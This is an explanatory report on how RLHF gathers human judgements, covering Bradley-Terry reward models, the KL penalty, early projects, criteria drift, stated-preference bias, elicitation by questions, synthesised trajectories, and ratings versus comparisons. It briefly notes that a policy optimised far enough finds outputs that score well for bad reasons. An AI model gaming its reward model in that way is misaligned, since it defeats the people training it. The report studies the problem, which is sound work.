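# Eliciting human preferences over model outputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback

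## What are judges asked to do, and how do their answers become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores the model's behaviour, and training moves the model towards behaviour that scores higher. The formula is easy to write for chess, where a win earns one point. Nobody knows how to write one for a tactful letter or a clear summary, but most people who see two letters can tell which they would rather send. In RLHF, people therefore compare or rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward.

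The second model is the *reward model*, and the model being trained is the *policy*. The literature calls the people who give feedback annotators, labelers, raters or evaluators; this report calls them all *judges*. An *output* is anything a judge assesses, such as an answer, a summary, an image or a stretch of a robot's movement. In a *comparison*, the judge picks the best of two or more outputs, while in a *rating*, the judge scores a single output on a fixed scale. The *feedback protocol* is the whole design of the judging task, including what appears on the screen, the question, the answer scale, the instructions and any aids.

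### One judgement from start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), uses an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgements on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers Jacob Zuma, which was out of date. GPT-4 answers that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggests checking a recent source because such things change. The judge prefers GPT-4's answer.

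That choice becomes a training example consisting of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The judge may have cared about the correct name, liked the caution, or just assumed the longer answer was better, but the example doesn't record the reason. The reward model can learn about reasons only from patterns across thousands of such examples.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect these numbers with choices, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

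$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal rewards the prediction is 50%. A difference of 1 predicts that judges prefer A 73% of the time, a difference of 2 predicts 88%, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices that judges actually made as probable as possible. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

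$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model already scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points above the Zuma answer. The loss is then 0.13, and training on this example changes the model little. If the model had scored the Ramaphosa answer 2 points below, the loss would be 2.13 and the example would push the scores about seven times as hard. Training fits the gap to many comparisons. If judges choose the Ramaphosa sort of answer in 73 out of 100 similar pairs, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. The gap therefore reflects how reliably judges choose one answer, not how much better they think it is, so a trivial improvement that everybody notices can produce a wider gap than a large one that only 60% of judges notice.

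In the last stage the policy writes fresh answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the one has moved from the other. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far enough will find outputs that score well for bad reasons. The effect on the example is easy to compute. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies its starting odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. With $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 2 that factor is 7.4, so a model that began by giving our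 two answers equally often would end up giving the Ramaphosa answer 88% of the time, counting only those two. A smaller $\beta$ makes the shift more extreme. There is also a cheaper way to use a reward model, *best-of-n*, which leaves the policy alone, draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

### What comparisons leave open

Add 100 to the reward of every possible answer to the South Africa question. Both terms of the difference rise by 100 and the difference stays where it was:

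$$\sigma\big((r(x,A)+c) - (r(x,B)+c)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Rewards of 1 and 0 give a predicted preference of 73% for the first answer, and so do rewards of 101 and 100, or −9 and −10. Because judges only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant $c$ added to the rewards can differ between prompts without changing any prediction. Choosing the less awful of two awful answers therefore produces the same kind of training example as choosing the better of two excellent ones, and more comparisons between the two awful answers cannot show that both are bad. Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

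In principle, the undetermined constant for each prompt matters little for training the policy. The policy only chooses among answers to a given prompt, so the constant drops out of that objective too. It matters a good deal to anyone who reads a score on its own, for instance to decide whether an answer is good enough to send. Engineers can set a zero point by convention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted all rewards so that answers written by people averaged zero. But they applied the same shift to every prompt, which leaves each prompt's own constant undetermined.

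Ratings do record the level. A judge who gives both answers 2 out of 7 has said that both are poor. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained reward models on ratings by rescaling the 1–7 scores to values $a'$ between 0 and 1 and minimising a regression loss, the squared error

$$\big(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'\big)^2$$

where $f(x,y)$ is the reward model's raw score. If 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1, a rating of 6 turns into 0.83, and the loss vanishes at a raw score of about 1.6. Each output now stands alone, which brings a burden of its own: one judge's 6 has to mean the same on Monday and on Friday, and the same as the next judge's 6. The two kinds of answer also do not reliably match, since Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons of the same outputs often disagreed.

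*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from a team at NVIDIA, found that regression and Bradley-Terry losses train almost equally good reward models when each is well set up. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the best regression model reached 93.0 and the best Bradley-Terry model 92.7. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons reached 93.7. These differences are small and come from one benchmark, but they fit the idea that ratings and comparisons carry somewhat different information.

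### From a backflip to a chat window

Two groups independently developed methods for learning behaviour from people's preferences in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) then made the approach work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their best-known demonstration was training a simulated robot to do a backflip.

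The learner was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Nobody had an obvious formula for a good backflip, and a person could not easily demonstrate one with Hopper's body. So a judge watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The reward model gave a number to each moment of a clip, and the totals for the two clips went into the Bradley-Terry formula. Three processes ran at the same time: Hopper practised against the current reward model, new pairs of clips went to the judge, and the reward model trained on all the answers so far. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour at under four seconds each, Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again.

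Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for human error. The plain formula predicts that a judge will almost never choose the worse clip if the gap in reward is wide enough. But people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the case, so the team assumed that 10% of answers were random, which caps any predicted probability at 95%.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better even when a program supplied perfectly accurate answers of both kinds, probably because rewards there varied widely in size, which makes scores hard to predict. On Atari games, neither kind worked consistently better.

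The backflip was an easy case because the researchers judged it themselves and a second or two of video showed nearly everything that mattered. Contractors given only a one- or two-sentence description of the task also did well on most of the standard robot tasks, where training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. In the game Qbert, however, the policy trained on human judgments never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to watch.

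When the output is text, the judge has to read it. Ouyang and colleagues set out what became the standard sequence. They first trained the model on answers written by people, then collected comparisons and fitted the reward model, and then optimised the policy. Their team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, moved the judging into a conversation. Crowdworkers paid by Anthropic typed a request to the model and saw two replies. They marked which was more helpful and honest on a scale that ran from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, and the chat continued from the reply they chose. Lambert describes the scale as having eight points, with no midpoint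 for a tie. The instructions asked workers who found the replies equally good or bad to press a button near the middle.

Bai and colleagues used little of that grading to train the reward model. They discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as simple choices of equal weight, whether the worker found one reply far better or only somewhat better. This probably wasted useful information, since in *HelpSteer2-Preference* a Bradley-Terry loss that used preference strength did better than one that ignored it.

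A second version of the interface asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and to choose the *more* harmful reply. This suited the study of harm, but the conversations grew more harmful as they went on, so the data gave the reward model examples of what to avoid and rarely included a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed much of this on asking for the more harmful reply, and advised others to have judges pick the better one.

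They used the reward model's score directly as the reward, and admitted there was "no good reason" for this beyond precedent. A different reward could, for example, penalise bad outputs more heavily. On helpfulness, the model's predicted preferences closely matched the workers' choices, but the match weakened at high scores, and optimisation pushes the policy towards high scores. So for about five weeks they put newly trained policies into the interface roughly once a week, collected comparisons of their outputs, and retrained. The helpfulness data totalled about 118,000 comparisons.

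### The parts of a protocol

Each of these projects made choices that another could have made differently. The table draws partly on the classification by Kaufmann and colleagues.

| Part of the protocol | Some of the options | A published case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per judgement | One, two, or a longer list to put in order | Ouyang and colleagues: four to nine answers |
| Amount of behaviour on show | A single step, a segment, a whole episode or conversation | Christiano and colleagues: clips of one to two seconds |
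| The judge's role | Observing, correcting, or producing an example | Bai and colleagues: some workers could edit a reply, and the edit then counted as the better version |
| The question | Overall quality, or one quality at a time | Bai and colleagues: helpfulness and harm in separate tasks |
| The answer scale | Forced choice, "equal", "cannot compare", strength of preference, a score | Bansal and colleagues: a 1–7 score in one task, a choice with an "equal" option in another |
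| Instructions and aids | A sentence or two, worked examples, help with checking | Bai and colleagues: sample replies with a comment on each |

With most of these options, a more informative answer takes more effort from the judge. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a judge who sees a single output has nothing to compare it with, while a long list is more informative but more tiring. A longer stretch of behaviour gives the judge context, but a verdict on the whole stretch doesn't show which moment led to it. An algorithm often chooses which outputs the judge sees.

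The design also includes how judges' answers are used in training. Bansal and colleagues discarded every "equal" verdict, on the grounds that a model cannot learn from a tie under a pairwise loss. Christiano and colleagues kept ties and split the weight evenly between the two clips. The loss is then lowest when both clips get the same reward, so the reward model can learn from ties.

### What is public in 2026

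Liu and colleagues still present training a reward model and then optimising the policy against it as the standard framework for language models. Newer alternatives include direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and checking answers with a program, which is often possible in fields such as mathematics and requires no judge. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep any ratings they collect as supplementary data. Professional workers supply much of the data through specialised vendors. A contract of about half a million dollars is considered small, and the data typically arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. Companies also collect choices from ordinary users, as when ChatGPT displays two answers and asks which is better.

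No public account of the judging tasks behind the leading models of 2026 is as detailed as that of the 2022 interface, which includes the wording of its instructions. Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them; the largest recent public sets of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections. Many newer teams replace human judges with AI feedback, meaning judgments from another model, or with a ready-made reward model. Outside the companies that train the latest leading models, no one knows how much those models rely on human feedback and how much on AI feedback.

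## Why show judges real outputs instead of asking them what they want?

Judging outputs is a roundabout way to learn what people want, since the choices come without reasons. Asking would be quicker.

The developers of a model that drafts condolence letters could ask people for a *principle*, such as "offer religious comfort only if the family is religious". They could describe a *case*, such as a death by suicide, and ask whether the letter should mention how the person died. They could also show people a *synthesised example*, a letter that the model has never written and perhaps never would, and ask them to judge it. Standard RLHF instead shows the judge two letters that the model wrote.

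The methods differ in how much a person has to imagine. Someone writing a good principle has to imagine all the letters it will cover. Someone answering a question about a described case has to imagine the letter that would follow. Someone judging a synthesised letter doesn't have to imagine any of the text, but may be spending time on a letter that no user will ever receive.

### Recognising what one cannot specify

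Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules. They use "values" to mean all of a person's detailed preferences, not general goals such as happiness or loyalty. Part of the complexity is factual. A system must recognise gender to apply a rule that mentions it, and they cite a test in which commercial gender classifiers with a 1% error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time. People can also have sound intuitions about particular cases without being able to state the rule behind them. Irving and Askell therefore propose asking people to judge many cases and training a model on their answers. If the training works, the model ends up with the same "fuzzy access to approximate rules" that people have.

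Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as with the backflip.

This is a good argument for asking judges about cases rather than relying on principles. But it doesn't favour real outputs over described dilemmas or invented letters, which are also cases. To prefer real outputs, we need a reason to think they contain things nobody would have thought to describe or invent.

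### Criteria that form during reading

The best direct evidence for that comes from a small study of software developers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool they had built to help developers write automatic checks on a language model's outputs. All nine had experience building products on language models, and each thought aloud while using the tool for up to 40 minutes. The outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had to pick up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. Participants chose criteria, marked outputs with a thumbs up or down, and then saw how well the automatic checks agreed with their marks.

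Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but their criteria kept changing as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began with the rule that all the items the model extracted must be proper nouns, and marked down any output that included something else. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to change "all" to "most".

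Hashtags caused a subtler problem. One participant noticed that the model sometimes listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to decide whether this broke the rule. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," that participant said. Two others had written the same criterion against hashtags but meant different things by it, which became clear only when they had outputs to mark. One didn't want Nike extracted at all, while the other wanted Nike without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only one person's marks.

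The study shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is among contractors who judge outputs for weeks, because it involved nine volunteers in one short session, nearly all working on a task that the researchers supplied. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as students' work comes in.

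Drift is also not always an improvement. Moving from "all" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to whatever the model manages. The study had no independent measure of quality to distinguish the two, and judges may have formed some of the new standards only by marking outputs. Either way, drift is a problem for a reward model, because training treats a judge's verdicts as one set even when the judge's standard changed partway through. Asking judges to be consistent can distort their verdicts too. One participant twice gave a thumbs down to an output they did not think was bad, to stay in line with their earlier marks.

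A written principle works better than judging outputs when a standard is easier to state than to see. Five participants distrusted their own marks on criteria that a program could assess better, typically word count. People can write "no more than 50 words" in a few seconds, but they often misjudge by eye whether an output meets that limit.

The study also roughly compares people's written criteria with their own marks. The nine participants rated how far they agreed that the finished checks matched their marks, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. But GPT-4 wrote the checks, so a poor match could just as easily arise because GPT-4 misinterpreted a criterion as because a participant didn't write what they meant.

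### Stated choices and real stakes

Economists have much more evidence that people describe their own preferences badly. Someone who says they would pay $30 for something often pays less when they actually have to pay, a gap known as *hypothetical bias*. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 studies that measured stated and actual values with the same question format. Across 83 observations, the median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35. The mean was 2.60, pulled up by a few extreme results, one as high as 25. The bias grew with the size of the stated amount, and it was smaller when people chose among options than when they had to name a figure.

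Estimates of the bias vary with the studies pooled. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate values by a factor of two. Researchers also disagree about the best question format. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, examined 47 papers to test the common belief that indirect methods, which infer a price from other answers, are more accurate than asking for the price directly. According to IfM's *Quick but not dirty*, a notice from Schmidt's own institute, indirect methods overestimated by 10 percentage points more than direct ones. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), which covers 67 studies, found that warning people about the bias beforehand, a technique called cheap talk, lowers stated values by about 20% on average.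 That would reduce a ratio of stated to actual value from 1.35 to about 1.1, but a ratio of 2 would still be 1.6.

It is tempting to count all this as evidence for showing judges real outputs, and I think most of it isn't.

The studies of hypothetical bias compare people who actually pay with people who only say they would. A contractor comparing two condolence letters is like the second group, even if the letters are real model outputs, because the contractor sends neither letter and loses nothing by choosing badly. Hypothetical bias is therefore a better reason to collect feedback from people the answer will affect, such as a ChatGPT user choosing between two replies to their own question, than to show contractors real outputs.

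The bias may also do less damage to comparisons than to ratings. If people stated twice the true value of everything, they would still put any two things in the right order. A comparison goes wrong only when the overstatement differs between the options. In the studies that Murphy and colleagues pooled, the ratio ranged from 0.76 to 25. It clearly varies between goods and settings, but this doesn't show how much it varies between two answers on one screen. It could vary there too. For example, a judge might prefer a thorough twelve-step exercise plan to a two-step one, while someone who had to follow one of them might choose the shorter one.

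### What five minutes of questions can bring out

A verdict on an output carries little information. If someone rejects an article about the stock market, the reason might be finance, the newspaper or a dull headline, and it takes many more verdicts to find out which. The sentence "I don't enjoy reading about finance" settles it at once. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, treat the choice of method as a trade-off between how well a model can predict the person and how much work the person has to do:

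$$\alpha \cdot \text{alignment} - \beta \cdot \text{cost}$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ express how much each matters. Their own method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), uses a language model to generate questions for a person, with each new question based on the answers so far.

The study had 388 participants, each of whom used one method for up to five minutes on one of three tasks. The article task was to learn what the participant likes to read, the moral task was to learn when they think it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and the email task was to learn which strings of characters they would accept as an email address. Each participant then judged a fixed set of test items for their task (16 articles, 28 bread-stealing situations or 54 strings), and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the record of their session.

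| Method | What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Judged real news articles drawn at random | Articles |
| Varied examples | Judged real news articles drawn in turn from 15 clusters | Articles |
| Written prompt | Wrote a paragraph about their own preferences | All three |
| Generated cases | Judged examples that GPT-4 made up | All three |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answered GPT-4's yes-or-no questions | All three |
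| Open questions | Answered GPT-4's open questions in their own words | All three |

The score was the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the answer the person then chose. If GPT-4 put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Li and colleagues measured the improvement in this score minute by minute and added it up over the session, so learning quickly raised a method's total.

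On that measure, open questions did better than written prompts in the article and email tasks and about as well in the moral task. In the article task, open questions also did better than both methods that had participants judge real articles. Participants generally found the interactive methods less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge generated cases or answer yes or no.

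An illustrative example from Li and colleagues suggests why questions help. A reader writes a paragraph about liking science and disliking finance but forgets to mention tennis. When asked about hobbies, the reader mentions tennis, and GPT-4 can then guess their reaction to an article about a tennis match. The questions do not seem to have changed people's minds, since the share of participants who said yes to each test item was about the same after an interview as after writing a paragraph.

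The GATE results are not enough reason to replace judging with interviews in RLHF. Part of the advantage was speed. At the end of the five minutes, the GATE methods were still generally ahead, but not always by a statistically significant margin, and Li and colleagues suggest that further questions may add little after the quick early gains. RLHF contractors, by contrast, keep adding judgments for weeks. Only the article task compared GATE with judging real examples, with about 30 people per method, and those examples were news articles, not a model's outputs. GATE also relies on what GPT-4 has learned about which tastes go together, which should work well for tastes in reading but less well for a quality that nobody has named yet.

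Most importantly, the experiment treats people's verdicts on concrete items as the truth to be predicted. It therefore shows that talking can be a faster way to predict those verdicts, but not whether a person's principles or their verdicts better express what they want. Participants who wrote a paragraph knew that a model would have to predict their later judgements from it, yet on two of the three tasks the paragraph led to worse predictions than five minutes of answers did. People evidently leave things out of their written principles that they could easily supply if asked.

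### Judging behaviour before it happens

Real outputs leave a more serious gap when the behaviour is dangerous. If a driving policy has never left the road, the judge has no clip of that behaviour to evaluate, and getting a real one would require a crash. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way round this called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization).

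It begins with recordings of behaviour in the environment, from which engineers train a model that predicts what will happen next after any action. A search program then uses this model to construct a stretch of behaviour $\tau$ that nobody has carried out, by maximising

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the behaviour according to the predictive model, and $J(\tau)$ measures how useful a judgement of it would be. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of $J$, each of which produces its own clips:

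- behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, where a judgement is likely to change their predictions;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which brings up false positives before a policy can exploit them;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds unsafe moments to the training data;
- behaviour as different as possible from anything the judge has already seen.

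The judge labels each moment as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models train on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the judge is satisfied. An agent acts in the real environment only after that.

The number $\lambda$ sets how realistic the clips must be. At zero, the search can produce situations that could never occur and that a person might not be able to interpret, while a high value keeps the clips close to familiar situations. The best setting varied by task. In a car-racing game, it allowed only behaviour that was possible under the predictive model. For recognising handwritten digits, an intermediate value worked best, and in a simple navigation task Reddy and colleagues needed to allow impossible jumps.

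That navigation task shows the method at its strongest. An agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. In training it started far from the trap and rarely came near it, so methods that relied on real behaviour collected no judgements about the trap. When the agent later started beside it, those methods failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one. But the researchers had designed the task so that real behaviour would miss the trap. The judge in all these experiments was also a program that had access to the true reward and could not be confused by a strange picture.

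Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used human judgments to train an agent to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, under instructions to stay safe. A predictive model trained on the recordings then generated video clips, and for each clip a contractor drew a curve of how good the behaviour was from moment to moment. Judging took only 10 hours. Of the 700 clips, 200 came from a search for especially high or low predicted reward. The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average, and training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining falls were accidents by the contractors while exploring.

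So people can make sense of synthesised clips, at least when the predictive model is good. It is less clear whether they can express their own preferences about them, because the contractors were applying a principle they had been given. Rahtz and colleagues told them to draw a curve that rose as the agent approached the nearest apple and went negative near the edge.

Synthesizing examples is far easier with text, since anyone can write a letter that a model must never send. The replies that Bai and colleagues' workers edited were already close to synthetic examples. Someone still has to think of each example, or a search has to find it.

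### Quick answers and considered answers

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* begins its argument with intuition, then gives reasons to distrust it. A direct question ("do you prefer A or B?") will mostly elicit fast, heuristic judgement, whereas Irving and Askell want a mixture of fast judgement and slow deliberation. They add that a direct answer may be wrong because the person lacks the relevant knowledge, as when a layman has to say whether an injury amounts to malpractice. The problem may also be too big for one person, like designing a transit system. And the right answer may depend on a community's customs, which one person's verdict doesn't reveal.

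They would rather have the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and a warning about their own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. One step towards it is to ask whether the person prefers A or B given a particular argument. In their example, a traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali leans towards Bali, learns that a passport won't arrive in time, and then learns that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each fact can reverse the choice, and a quick judgement would have taken neither into account.

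How long a judge takes is separate from whether the output is real. The judge in Christiano and colleagues' study watched real behaviour and answered in under four seconds, while someone could spend an hour on a described case. Asking people questions can also involve real outputs. In Irving and Askell's proposal, some questions ask people to judge actions that the system itself proposes, and the questions change as the system learns new kinds of action.

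The two halves of their argument are in some tension, though. If people often have correct intuitions that they can't explain, they may abandon some of them when made to weigh arguments. Irving and Askell accept that nobody knows how reflective equilibrium behaves in actual humans, whose moral judgements come from a messy combination of processes in which reasoning has a limited role, so they call for experiments on people. Deliberation looks safest when judges are missing a fact, as with the passport, and riskiest when the judgement depends on taste, as with the tone of a condolence letter.

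### What the judge of a real output still has to imagine

A contractor comparing two condolence letters can read exactly what each one says, but has to guess how it would be received without knowing the widow, the sender, or what the dead man was like. Nearly everything that makes the letters good or bad is therefore hypothetical to the contractor. Lambert lists as open questions whether labels that people produce at work transfer to end users, and whether those people follow their instructions or their own values. The instructions are written principles, so even ordinary RLHF data combine a company's rules with a judge's reactions.

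"Real or hypothetical" therefore covers three separate distinctions: whether what is being judged exists, whether the need is the judge's own, and whether the judge is affected by the result.

| Situation | Does the thing under judgement exist? | Is the need the judge's own? | Does the judge live with the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor comparing two condolence letters | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT user choosing between replies to their own question | Yes | Yes | Often |
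| GATE participant answering questions about what they like to read | No | Yes | No |
| Contractor judging a synthesised fall from the arena | No | No | No |
| Shopper paying with their own money | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Criteria drift is evidence about the first of these columns, since seeing actual outputs changed people's standards, and hypothetical bias is evidence about the last. The interviews worked as well as they did partly because the participants described their own tastes. A contractor answering the same questions on behalf of a stranger would have much less to say.

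For the condolence letters, this suggests dividing the work. The sender can say in a minute whether the family is religious, which no number of comparisons by contractors would reveal. Contractors can judge the tone of real drafts, which written rules capture least well. A letter that jokes about the death has to be synthesised for them to judge, because a reasonably good policy will almost never write one. Neither the sender nor the contractors can report how the widow took the letter, unless the protocol waits to show the judge what happened next.

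## Do ratings and comparisons of the same outputs give the same reward model?

A judge can score each draft of a condolence letter or pick the better of two. If both formats measured the same preference, developers could choose between them on cost alone. They could also convert ratings into comparisons without collecting more judgments, since a letter rated 5 beats one rated 4. Developers do rely on that conversion. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes building training pairs by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

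Ratings and comparisons could give different reward models because judges are inconsistent, in which case collecting more judgements would reduce the difference. Scoring outputs could also draw attention to different qualities than choosing between them does. More judgements would then make the estimates from each format more precise, but the two reward models would still differ.

### Five hundred pairs, judged both ways

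Bansal and colleagues tested the conversion on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, which wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge 500 pairs of these answers. Thirteen workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, while thirteen others saw two answers and chose one or marked them as equal. Both groups were told to weigh accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own subjective judgement. Four workers judged each item, and the analysis combined three of their judgements.

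The table sets the verdicts implied by the ratings against the verdicts from direct comparison, as percentages of all pairs.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Ratings and comparisons agree on 40.6% of pairs, which is why Bansal and colleagues report that they disagree about 60% of the time. Most of this disagreement involves ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, which is 34% of the pairs where both produced a winner.

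A tie on one form and a winner on the other is weak evidence that the two conflict, because the forms produced ties differently. The comparison form had an "equal" button with the note "Use Sparingly". On the rating form, two outputs tied whenever they got the same score, which is likely when about 80% of scores are above 4. In a related analysis, Bansal and colleagues averaged three workers' ratings and rounded to a whole number. If they did so here too, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would count as a tie.

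However, 40.6% agreement is only about 8 percentage points above chance. Two formats with these shares of ties and winners would agree on 33% of pairs even if their verdicts were independent.

In the same test on 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, the two formats agreed on 42% of pairs. In 49%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 9% they gave opposite winners. The comparison prompt required GPT-3.5-Turbo to choose one of the two answers. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the choice changed, so the 47% of comparisons that count as ties are pairs on which its choice depended on which answer came first.

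### Unsteady judges or different preferences?

Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement between workers using the same format. They checked the majority verdict of three workers on each comparison against a fourth worker's, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. If we score the two formats against each other by the same rule, agreement is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45%). Changing the format therefore altered the verdict about as much as asking one more person to do the same comparison.

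This doesn't show that format is irrelevant. The majority vote of three workers is steadier than one worker's judgment, so two panels of three using the same format should agree more than 62.7% of the time. The study had no separate second panel to measure how much more. Picking a different three of the four workers hardly changed the rate of disagreement, but those panels overlap, and a stable rate is consistent with either explanation.

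Noise probably accounts for much of the disagreement between the two formats. The average gap in ratings was 1.58 points when both formats gave the same winner and 1.28 when they gave opposite winners. One worker's rating typically differed from the average of three others by 1.08. With errors of that size, many small gaps will favor the wrong output by chance.

### What happened when the reward models chose

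The human judgements were too few for training, so Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. Human workers judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons.

| Alpaca's answer | Win rate under human comparison | Gain over a random answer, comparison | Gain over a random answer, ratings |
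|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.9% | | |
| Best of 64, rating-trained reward model | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Best of 64, comparison-trained reward model | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

When people compared outputs, the comparison-trained reward model led by 5.9 points in win rate. When they rated outputs, the difference was only 0.7 points. A win rate over 553 instructions has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so the 0.7-point difference could easily be noise, while the 5.9-point lead is large enough to take seriously. A team would therefore conclude that comparisons make better training data only if it evaluated by comparison. The study had no third measure of quality to show whether that conclusion is right.

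The two reward models also used different losses, so the training method could have caused the difference. To check this, Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons, dropped the ties and trained a reward model on the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss. They used RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, as the reward model and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator.

| Evaluation format | Trained on comparisons | Trained on ratings | Trained on ratings converted to comparisons |
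|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47.3% | 43.9% | 45% |
| Ratings | 42.0% | 47.7% | 46% |

Each reward model still did better when the evaluation used its own format. Conversion narrowed both gaps by about a third, which suggests that most of the difference came from the labels and not the loss. It also discarded more than half of the pairs as ties. But GPT-3.5-Turbo both labeled the training data and judged the final outputs here, and a reward model trained to imitate its ratings should do well when GPT-3.5-Turbo is the rater. The human evaluation is better evidence because the workers hadn't produced the training labels.

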